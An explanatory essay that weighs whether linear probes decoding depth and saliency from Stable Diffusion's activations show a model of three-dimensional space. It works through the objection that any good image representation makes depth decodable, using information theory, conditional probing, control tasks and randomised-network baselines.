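# The objection that depth and layout can be decoded from any good image representation

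## What depth probes claim and what the objection says

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn text into pictures. The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images without explicit information about depth, yet its pictures tend to look like views of a three-dimensional scene. For example, a road narrows toward the horizon, and a parked car hides part of the wall behind it.

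Depth probing is a way to study what an image-generating network computes as it produces a picture. A researcher records the network's internal numbers, fits a simple formula to them, and checks whether the formula gives the distance of each part of the scene from the viewer. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, did this with Stable Diffusion and took the result as evidence that the generator had learned something about three-dimensional scenes. The objection is that a picture with perspective and shadows already contains information about depth, so any network that represents the picture well should pass the same test, whether or not it has a model of space.

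### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it works mostly on a compressed form of the image. A separate network, the image autoencoder (or VAE, for variational autoencoder), compresses the image. Its encoder turns a picture of $H \times W$ pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid called the latent, which is $m$ times smaller on each side and has four numbers per cell. With $m = 8$, a 512 by 512 picture (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 by 64 latent (16,384 numbers). The decoder turns latents back into pictures.

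The diffusion model itself learns to remove noise from latents. During training, engineers take a clean latent $z_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original survives: near 1 the latent is almost clean, near 0 it is almost pure noise. Given the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$, one can solve the same equation for the clean latent. The solution is the clean-sample estimate, the model's current prediction of the finished output:

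$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose a latent contains a single number. If its clean value is 2, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the mixture is 1.866. A network that predicts noise of 0.8 instead of 1 then estimates the clean value as about 2.35. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ magnifies errors in the predicted noise, especially when the latent is noisiest.

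To make a new picture, the system starts from random noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise, and the system removes part of it and passes the result to the next step. Chen and colleagues used 15 steps. A text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into numbers that the network uses at every step. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into an image.

At each denoising step, the network's layers compute large arrays of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues focused on self-attention layers, in which each position in the grid can use information from every other position. Such a layer outputs a grid coarser than the picture, with a long list of numbers at each position, and a probe takes these lists as its input.

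### How researchers fit and score a linear probe

A depth probe predicts a depth map, an image-sized grid that gives each pixel's distance from the viewer. Generated scenes have no physical depth to measure, so Chen and colleagues ran the finished images through MiDaS, an off-the-shelf model that estimates depth from a single image. MiDaS gives relative inverse depth, so a cup one metre away gets four times the value of a wall four metres away, but the actual distances in metres remain unknown. They also used a coarser label, the saliency mask, which marks the pixels of the main foreground object, and generated these masks with another off-the-shelf model, TRACER.

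The probe is a weighted sum. Suppose a layer has only three activations at some position, with the values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 1. The predicted depth there is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2. Applying the same weights at every position gives a coarse depth map, which interpolation then stretches to the size of the picture. In symbols, with $a$ for the activations and $W$ for the weights:

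$$\hat d = \mathrm{Interp}(W a)$$

Researchers fit $W$ so that the predictions match the labels as closely as possible on one set of images, then test it on others. The generator's weights don't change. Chen and colleagues started with 1,000 generated images, discarded those that were corrupted, offensive or without depth, and used 246 of the remaining 617 for fitting and 371 for testing. They fitted a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps, which made 240 probes for depth and 240 for saliency.

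According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Alain and Bengio named probes in work that measured how much a linear classifier could recover at different layers. The classifier is deliberately simple. A weighted sum at one position cannot compare the top of the picture with the bottom, or detect that two edges converge. If a linear probe recovers depth that depends on such comparisons, the network must already have made them. People therefore find success with a linear probe more impressive than success with a large decoder, which might compute the depth itself.

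Four measures of success come up constantly.

- **RMSE**, the root mean squared error, is the typical size of a miss. For four pixels with true depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 and predictions 1, 2, 3 and 6, the squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their mean is 1 and its root is 1. Lower is better.
- **R²** compares the probe with someone who guesses the average everywhere. On the same four pixels the average is 2.5, and the squared errors of that guess add up to 5 against the probe's 4. So R² is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A perfect probe gets 1, and one worse than the average gets a negative score.
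- **Dice** measures the overlap of two masks: twice the number of shared pixels, divided by the sizes of both masks added together. If an object covers 4 of 10 pixels and the probe marks 6, of which 3 are right, Dice is 6/10 = 0.6.
- **Chance level** is the score of a guess that makes no use of the activations. It differs from measure to measure. For an angle, a random guess is wrong by 90 degrees on average; Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, uses that figure as the floor in a study of whether vision models encode the direction a camera faces.

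In the Dice example, somebody who had learned nothing could score 8/14, about 0.57, by marking all ten pixels as the object. The probe's 0.6 is barely above that floor. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore reports a probe's gain over a floor as a share of the gap between the floor and a ceiling. With "mark everything" as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, our 0.6 covers about 7 per cent of the gap.

### The claim under attack

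Chen and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion only memorises superficial correlations between pixel values and words, or learns an underlying model of objects such as cars and roads and how they are usually placed. Linear probes recovered depth maps and saliency masks from its activations far better than probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The probes also worked at early denoising steps, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. When the researchers changed the activations during generation, the layout and depth of the output also changed. They concluded that their findings add to the evidence that "neural networks learn to create world models in the context of image synthesis".

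Chen and colleagues based that conclusion on interventions as well as decoding. On the project's web page, they write that accurate probes indicate high mutual information between activations and scene (knowing one tells you a lot about the other), but that a further test is needed to tell whether the activations cause the scene's layout. They used the interventions as that test, so a critic who objects only to the decoding leaves part of their case unanswered.

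### The objection, step by step

Put carefully, the argument runs:

1. The finished image carries depth cues, such as perspective, occlusion, shading and the apparent size of familiar things. They suffice for estimating depth.
2. The activations determine the finished image.
3. So depth is recoverable from the activations.
4. So recovering depth from the activations does not show that the model has a representation of three-dimensional space.

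Step 1 is hard to dispute in the 2023 experiment, because MiDaS computed every depth label from the finished picture alone. A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would therefore have recovered a property of the image.

Step 2 needs care because the finished picture depends on more than one denoising step. The activations at a given step, together with the noisy latent, determine the clean-sample estimate at that step, but later steps can still change the result. If the procedure adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture, but one layer's activations early in the process may not do so by themselves. The objection is most secure near the end of generation, where the estimate and the finished picture nearly coincide.

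The biggest gap is in the move to step 3. "Recoverable" means that some calculation, possibly an enormously complicated one, gets from the activations to depth. A JPEG file also determines a photograph, but no one expects a weighted sum of its bytes to yield a depth map. The probe found depth in a form that a weighted sum can use. To account for that result, the objector has to add that any *good* representation of a picture will make depth easy to extract, which is a claim about networks that experiments can test.

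Step 4 depends on what "representing space" means. If it means only that depth is linearly readable, the probe settles the question. Chen and colleagues and their critics both require more than that. They require an internal description of the scene that the generator uses to determine what the picture will look like.

The objection comes in two strengths, and they deserve separate treatment because different evidence bears on them.

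The strong form of the objection is that decoding depth proves nothing. If depth must be decodable from every network that represents pictures well, then a probe would succeed whether or not the model had a representation of space, so its success favours neither side.

The weak form of the objection is that decoding proves little without controls. The probe's success may be evidence, but we can't tell how strong it is until someone measures how well the same kind of probe does without using the trained generator.

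Suppose a probe would succeed 95 times in 100 on models that represent space. If it would also succeed 90 times in 100 on good image models that do not, its success raises the odds that a model represents space by a factor of only 1.06. If controls bring the second figure down to 20 in 100, the factor is 4.75. On the strong form of the objection, both figures are in effect 100, and no control will ever lower the second. This is a claim about every good image model, so a single one from whose activations the same probe decoded depth poorly would refute it. No such counterexample can refute the weak form, because it is a demand for baselines, which researchers meet by running them.

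A network may carry depth information and fail to use it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on a set of rendered scenes, a readout from the model Qwen picked the closer of two objects correctly in 99.0% of examples, while Qwen itself answered correctly in 42.8%. Both forms of the objection to depth probes concern an earlier question, which is what the presence of the information shows.

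### Who holds what

The critics below address different parts of this argument. None of them sets it out in the four steps above, and none is writing about depth in image generators.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) come closest to the strong form of the objection in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They argue that the factors behind an image can be read out linearly from any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, once there are enough features. A probe could then be highly accurate even if those factors account for only a small share of the network's activity. They study vision encoders, which analyse images instead of generating them. They don't go as far as the strong form, because they also propose stricter tests and report that training gives encoders more structure than random features have.

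Ding's worry is about step 1, and it is exactly the weak form of the objection. When the pictures used to fit and test a probe come from the same range of camera positions, a few measurements of the image, such as how large each object appears and where its shadow falls, are enough to work out the viewing direction. A successful probe may be picking up those measurements, so its accuracy there, in Ding's words, "says little". As a control, Ding tests probes outside their coverage (the range of camera positions on which they were fitted) and concludes that most of the models encode more than the simple measurements.

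In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) starts from step 2. The models generate human movement from text, and each computes its clean-sample estimate from its activations and its other inputs. Even if a probe on the activations beats a readout of the estimate, the estimate may still hold all the same information in a less convenient form. Ghorbani looked for hidden physical information in these models and, after reading out the estimate as carefully as the activations, found almost none. The one clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall. This exception is a reason to class Ghorbani's argument under the weak form too, because it shows that the comparison can favor the activations.

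Gary Marcus is a more public advocate of the contrast behind step 4. In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he calls Sora, OpenAI's video generator, at best a "semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", and he considers how the world works a fundamentally different matter. If we accept that distinction, a decoded depth map alone does not settle whether it belongs with how the world looks or how the world works.

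On the other side, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) makes the most ambitious claim, presenting larger video models as a promising path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world". This forecast about scaling goes well beyond what a depth probe could establish. Researchers who study activations make narrower claims. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) hold that video diffusion models "know more than they show". According to Ghorbani, their linear probe on the model's activations could distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, while a linear probe on the clean latent did no better than chance. They inferred from this that the diffusion model had constructed the signal. In reply, Ghorbani applied one fixed nonlinear operation to the latent, measuring the size of local changes from frame to frame,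 and a linear readout could then find the signal there too.

*Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) gives defenders more practical evidence. A small added network could predict collisions from a video generator's activations before the generator had produced the frames, and the activations were more useful for choosing a safe route than latents or pixels. Without guidance, the same generator produced video that passed through the obstacle on most routes.

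## What a successful probe can show in principle

A theorem of information theory guarantees that for every image generator, good or bad, some calculation recovers depth from its activations. But that calculation may be arbitrarily complicated, and a linear probe can only perform very simple ones.

### Why an unrestricted readout has to succeed

Let $y$ be the depth that MiDaS assigns to one pixel, rounded to one of eight levels. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ before anyone looks at anything. If the eight levels are equally likely, it is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. After somebody has looked at some data $X$, the uncertainty that remains on average is $H(y \mid X)$. The mutual information is the reduction:

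$$I(y; X) = H(y) - H(y \mid X)$$

If $X$ always narrows the eight levels to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits.

The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on $X$ can add to the mutual information between $X$ and $y$. Anyone who has $X$ can already do the calculation, so its result cannot further reduce their uncertainty about $y$.

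Apply this to the last denoising step. Let $a$ be all the activations at that step and $z_t$ the noisy latent that the network receives. Anyone who has both can finish the step and decode the image, so

$$I(y; \text{image}) \le I(y; a, z_t)$$

MiDaS labels make the left side as large as it can be. MiDaS computes $y$ from the image, so the image determines $y$, and $I(y; \text{image})$ equals $H(y)$, the full 3 bits. The right side cannot exceed $H(y)$ either, so it is also 3 bits. One readout that extracts all 3 bits finishes the denoising step, runs the decoder, and then runs MiDaS. It makes no mistakes, but it would also make none on a generator that pasted together stored photographs, and a similar readout would recover the number of red pixels in the picture. The strong form of the objection is therefore correct for readouts of unlimited complexity.

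Unfortunately for the objector, the same reasoning proves far too much. Ghorbani extends the inequality by one more link. The network computes its activations from the noisy latent and the prompt $u$, so

$$I(y; a, z_t) \le I(y; z_t, u)$$

Mutual information does not account for how much computation is needed to extract an answer. If an image generator adds no fresh noise after it starts, the initial grid of random static and the prompt "a parked car" together contain, by this measure, the whole depth map before the network has computed anything. Yet nobody would call the static a model of space.

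The inequality also covers all the activations at a step, while Chen and colleagues' probes read one layer, one position at a time. The activations at a single position may not determine the picture. If the prompt enters the network again after the chosen layer, it must also appear on the right-hand side with $a$ and $z_t$, as in Ghorbani's treatment of MotionDiffuse, a motion generator.

### The case for the best-performing probe

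Researchers on language models met this problem earlier. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) considered BERT, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Different sentences almost certainly give different lists, so in principle one can reconstruct the sentence from them. The lists therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The researchers concluded that perfect probes would give insight into language but none into the representations. Likewise, a perfect depth probe would teach us about pictures and about MiDaS, but not about the representation being probed.

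They also drew a practical conclusion that surprised people in the field, where many preferred simple probes. A probe that assigns a probability $q(y \mid x)$ to each answer gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(y; X) \ge H(y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The last term is the average surprisal of the right answer under the probe's probabilities. The bound falls short of the mutual information only because those probabilities differ from the true ones, so a better probe always gives a better estimate. To measure mutual information, you should therefore use the best-performing probe you can build, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues accept that such a probe may have "learned the task", which they consider no different from finding the information in the representation.

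Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard this advice is to follow. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its lists also identify the word. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits; a probe on fastText left 0.39 and one on BERT left 0.23. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, although the researchers had trained 50 candidate probes for each estimate. They blamed the finite training data. So even people who want an unrestricted readout end up with a restricted one, and the researchers closed by urging the field to pursue "ease of extraction".

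### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that fits. Choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readouts, each of which takes $X$ and returns a probability for every possible $y$. The remaining uncertainty is then the average surprise of the best readout in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

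Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that readout $f$ gives to the right answer $y$ after seeing $x$, and "inf" means the lowest value that readouts in the set can reach or approach. The usable information is the improvement over the best guess without $X$, which they write with an empty-set sign:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid X)$$

Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a readout in $\mathcal{V}$ can make, $\mathcal{V}$ also contains a readout that makes that prediction whatever the input. This ensures that the quantity is never negative. It equals mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, and measures the information a linear probe can extract when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear readouts.

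Computation can increase usable information without increasing mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decipher it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But an ordinary language classifier gets almost nothing from the message until it is decrypted.

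Depth researchers already measure this quantity. Xu and colleagues show that for linear readouts with a fixed bell-shaped spread around each prediction, usable information is R² times the variance of the labels, up to the choice of units. In the earlier four-pixel example, mean squared error fell from 1.25 to 1, which gave an R² of 0.2. If no linear probe could do better, the usable information would be 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, the same as the drop in error.

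The objector needs the extra premise about good image representations because the data-processing inequality does not guarantee that a linear probe will achieve a high R².

How well a study can estimate the quantity depends on the readouts it allows. For linear readouts, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Chen and colleagues fitted their probes on 246 pictures. These contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar depths, so the pictures provide far fewer independent examples than pixels.

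### A world with two pixels

A case small enough to work out by hand shows the difference between the two kinds of information. Suppose a picture has just two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and all four pictures are equally likely. The label is "far" if the pixels differ and "near" if they match. Like a MiDaS label, it is computed from the picture alone. The table also gives the values of four possible hidden units, where relu keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

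| $x_1, x_2$ | Label | AND | OR | relu$(x_1 - x_2)$ | relu$(x_2 - x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | far | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | near | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pixels determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. If the readouts are restricted to logistic regression, each one computes a weighted sum $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability of "far", $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. It predicts "far" when $s$ is positive and "near" when $s$ is negative.

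Because $s$ is a weighted sum, its values on the four pictures are tied together:

$$s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0) - s(0,0)$$

To get the first three pictures right, $s(0,0)$ must be negative and the other two positive. Then $s(1,1)$ is larger than either of them, and the readout is most confident about the one picture it gets wrong. With the values −1, 1, 1 and 3, its average surprise is about 1.44 bits. Always answering "fifty-fifty" gives an average surprise of 1 bit, and no choice of weights does better. With all the weights at zero, the average surprise is flat in every direction, and because it is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, this flat point is its minimum. The usable information in the pixels is therefore 0 bits.

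Yet a linear threshold that answers "far" whenever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds one half gets three of the four pictures right. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, even though the pixels contain zero usable information. Whether a study finds anything to decode could therefore depend on whether it reports accuracy or bits.

When the same kind of readout receives the hidden units AND and OR, the sum $s = 10(\text{OR} - \text{AND}) - 5$ is 5 for both "far" pictures and −5 for both "near" ones. The average surprise falls to about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as you like, so the usable information is the full bit. The hidden units have the same values for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so they created this usable information even though they discarded part of the picture.

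A defender of depth probing will say that the probe's success shows that the layer did something the probe could not do. I think this is right, but the last two columns show how little the layer may have had to do. The units relu$(x_1 - x_2)$ and relu$(x_2 - x_1)$ add up to 1 exactly when the pixels differ, so they too give a logistic readout the full bit. These units are just contrast detectors, which need no training and could easily arise by chance. If a unit's two weights get their signs at random and independently, the signs are opposite half the time. So a successful linear readout shows that useful computation took place between the pixels and the probe. It does not show whether learning about scenes contributed to that computation, which a randomised network can help to determine.

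### What activations add to a baseline

Suppose a critic proposes a baseline $B$, such as the pixels. The usual comparison fits one probe to the activations and another to the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can hide what the activations contribute. Their example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation scores worse than one on the words, and the difference is negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Similarly, a layer might encode depth only where the rule "lower in the picture means nearer" fails, such as at a lamp hanging close to the camera.

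Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe gets the baseline alone, the other gets the baseline and the activations together, and the difference estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid B, a)$$

In the two-pixel world, suppose the baseline is the pixels and the layer contains only the AND unit. The label is always "near" when AND is 1, and is "far" in two cases out of three when AND is 0. On average about 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain, so a probe gets 0.31 bits from AND alone. It gets none from the pixels alone, so subtracting the baseline leaves the layer's gain at 0.31 bits. But $x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{AND}$ is 1 exactly when the pixels differ, so a probe with both inputs gets the full bit. The conditional gain is 1 bit, more than three times the gain found by subtraction.

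The method changed a result about ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers. Subtracting a word-only baseline yielded 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When both probes also received the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit had come from a loss of information about word identity.

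For continuous labels such as depth, Ghorbani proves a formula that converts R² into conditional usable information. It assumes readouts that predict a bell curve of adjustable width, and a larger probe that can do everything the baseline probe can:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to y \mid B) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{1 - R^2_B}{1 - R^2_{B,a}}$$

A rise in R² from 0.60 to 0.65 is a gain of about 0.10 bits, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain of 0.5 bits, because the second rise halves the remaining error variance. With unlimited data the gain cannot be negative, so a negative result means the larger probe was harder to fit. Ghorbani uses the model's own clean-sample estimate as the baseline.

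A probe's result is more informative when the baseline is harder to beat. The two contrast detectors add a full bit to the pixels even though they have no model of scenes.

### Control tasks and the probe's own abilities

A probe can also score well by memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control task to measure this. They drew a random part of speech for each distinct word and used it as the label wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might be a preposition throughout. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

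On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random ones with 71.2 per cent, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer did about as well on the real parts of speech, at 97.3 per cent, but it also reached 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so it could have learned almost any labels. Its selectivity was 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing accuracy on the real parts of speech.

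Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for memorisation, because memorisation is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

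Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. Depth maps have no words, and their labels are continuous, so a researcher probing for depth has to decide what to randomise.

One control is to give each picture the depth map of another. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) similarly shuffles numerical labels ten times, averages the resulting errors, and reports the share of this control error that the real probe eliminates. If a depth probe has an error of 0.3 on the real maps and 0.5 on shuffled ones, the share is 0.4. When whole maps are swapped, the ground at the bottom of a picture is still usually near. A probe can learn this average arrangement if the activations reveal position, so the control error is a floor on the error of a probe that uses only position in the picture.

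Another option is to draw a random depth for each grid position and use the same random map for every picture. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses labels of this kind for positions in a chain of reasoning. For depth, a probe's success on these labels would measure how easily it can decode position from the activations.

The closest analogue of Hewitt and Liang's design would be to sort small image patches by appearance into, say, a thousand kinds and assign each kind a random depth. If a probe learns these labels well, it might be succeeding on real depth only by memorising how far away each kind of patch usually is, for example that smooth blue patches are far away and coarse gravel is near.

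These controls don't answer the objection about good image representations. They test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or from the representation, and the objector already grants that it comes from the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang's figures give reason for caution about what such encoding implies. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6 per cent with a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Training on context increased selectivity, but a good deal of it was available without that training.

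### Decodable, used and represented

Even if a probe is selective and beats every baseline, it doesn't show whether the generator uses the depth information in its activations. Belinkov attributes this limit to the method, because researchers train the probe after the model, on recorded activations, and the model's own task plays no further part. In the two-pixel world, a probe could read the AND and OR units just as well if the next layer multiplied both by zero.

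Belinkov cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a linguistic property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still decode the property. Something similar could happen with depth. To paint a round vase, a generator has to darken it gradually toward the edges. This shading correlates with the curve of the surface, so a probe may decode depth even if the generator only needed the shading. Researchers can test this directly by removing a property and checking whether the model performs worse, but the experiments Belinkov reviews give conflicting results about how often models use what probes find.

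Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about the same inference. Neuroscientists train classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at. The "decoder's dictum", as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call it in *Decoding the Brain*, holds that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false, though they also suggest how to improve on it. Researchers still draw the inference. *Canonical template tracking*, for example, treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

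*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* uses a simulation to illustrate one way the inference goes wrong. In the simulation, the binary form of numbers was decoded from features of their decimal form. The decoding succeeded even though these are different ways of writing numbers, because a systematic mapping connects them.

Depth has mappings of this kind too. For a level camera 1.5 metres above a flat floor, with a focal length of 500 pixels, a point on the floor that appears 100 pixels below the horizon is 7.5 metres away, and one that appears 200 pixels below it is 3.75 metres away. Inverse depth, which is what MiDaS estimates, is therefore directly proportional to the distance below the horizon in the image. If a network recorded only how far below the horizon each patch of floor appears, a linear probe would recover the floor's inverse depth perfectly, even though the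 network had recorded only positions in the image.

Defenders of decoding can reasonably reply that a network's layers typically begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can read whatever a linear probe can. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may show whether the rest of the system could easily use the information. Linear decoding is therefore better evidence of use than decoding with a large network, but it shows only that the network could use the information.

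In 2023, Harding proposed three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, play a causal role in a particular task, and be capable of misrepresenting the property. The third criterion is meant to let representation explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in some domain. It also objects to tying representation to one task at a time, because this makes the resulting explanations less general.

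In the dispute about image generators, the requirement that the model use its description of the scene is hard to give up, because a description with no effect on the picture would not support Chen and colleagues' claim, whatever we call it.

The requirement about error is harder to apply because a generator does not observe a scene that it could get wrong. Its activations are more like a plan than a report. Suppose a probe halfway through generation places a wall behind a car, but MiDaS places the wall in front in the finished picture. The activations may have misrepresented the outcome, or the plan may have changed in the remaining steps. The probe may also have decoded the activations incorrectly, or MiDaS may have estimated the picture's depth incorrectly. To call the mismatch an error of the generator, a researcher would have to rule out the other explanations, which a probe score alone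 cannot do.

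## Random networks and the image autoencoder as controls

Chen and colleagues compared their probes on the trained diffusion model with the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights and on the image autoencoder. Probes on the trained model performed much better than those on either control. How much this counts against the objection depends on how well probes on the two controls could have performed.

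### The 2023 experiment in full

Chen and colleagues generated each picture from a different prompt in LAION-Aesthetics v2, a collection of captioned images also used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. They removed the visibly corrupted pictures, about 10 per cent of the total, along with other unsuitable ones, including every picture in which TRACER detected no salient object. That left the 246 pictures for fitting and the 371 for testing.

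A depth probe has one weight for each activation that its layer computes at a grid position, so it has 320, 640 or 1,280 weights, depending on the layer. A saliency probe has twice as many because it computes two scores for each position, one for "object" and one for "background", and picks the higher.

The diffusion network first shrinks its grid and then enlarges it. At the last step, a layer in the enlarging half had the lowest depth error, an RMSE of 0.474. Its grid has 16 by 16 positions, so each prediction covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels before interpolation. Two layers with the same grid in the shrinking half had errors of 0.559 and 0.519, and the layer with the coarsest grid, 8 by 8, had an error of 0.594. Convolutional layers, which combine each position only with its neighbours, generally did worse. They improved only where the grid was so small that a filter three positions wide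 covered much of the picture. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that depth requires information from the whole scene.

| Source of activations | Step | Saliency (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained diffusion model | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained diffusion model | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised network, best layer | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
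| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

One figure caption in the paper puts the final depth error at 0.50 instead of 0.47, which makes no difference to the comparisons.

### Labels that come from the picture

MiDaS and TRACER take only the finished image as input. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a study of depth in a vision-language model, calls this kind of label source an "image-computable teacher". A probe fitted on such labels learns to reproduce the teacher's output, including its mistakes. For example, if a generated living room has a painting of a long avenue on the wall and MiDaS assigns the avenue a large distance, the probe scores better by making the same mistake than by predicting a flat wall.

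The teachers also affected which pictures stayed in the sample. Chen and colleagues excluded corrupted pictures, partly because estimators trained on natural images perform poorly on them, and also dropped pictures on which TRACER failed. The scores therefore come from pictures on which off-the-shelf estimators can be expected to work, and these probably have clearer depth cues than the generator's output as a whole.

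Measured depth might make better labels. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used depth recorded with the indoor photographs in NYU Depth V2 to probe a vision transformer, a network that cuts a photograph into patches and lets every patch use information from the others. Researchers could test an image generator in a similar way, using real photographs. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (Loos and Linhardt, 2025) ran real photographs through Stable Diffusion by adding noise to their latents and recording the activations.

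Measured labels would remove the teacher's mistakes, but the objection would still apply. The network would still receive only the photograph, the noise and a prompt, so a critic could still attribute the probe's success to cues in the photograph. Measured labels would also introduce distance in metres, which often can't be determined from a picture. A doll's house photographed from close by can look like a real house photographed from across the street.

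### How bad are the randomised network's scores?

The lower of the two Dice scores, 0.30 against 0.85, may be worse than a blind guess. If the object covers a share $p$ of the picture, marking every pixel as "object" scores $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds 0.30 when $p$ is more than about 18 per cent.

The paper doesn't report how large the objects were, but a later experiment allows a rough estimate. The researchers moved each mask by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, and the median Dice between the moved and original masks was still 0.46. A square object would need sides of about 326 pixels to overlap that much with its moved copy, so it would cover about 40 per cent of a 512 by 512 picture. Labelling every pixel as part of the object would then score about 0.58. Objects cut off by the edge of the picture would lower the estimate, but even if an object covered only a quarter of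 the picture, labelling every pixel would score 0.40.

A fitted probe can lose to such a crude guess because Chen and colleagues fitted the saliency probes to give the right class a high probability at each pixel. If the activations are useless and most pixels are background, the best such probe labels every pixel as background, and its Dice is 0. An uninformative probe can score anything from 0 to nearly 0.6, depending on which class it tends to predict. The randomised network's 0.30 shows that its probe failed, but the gap between 0.30 and 0.85 exaggerates how much training added.

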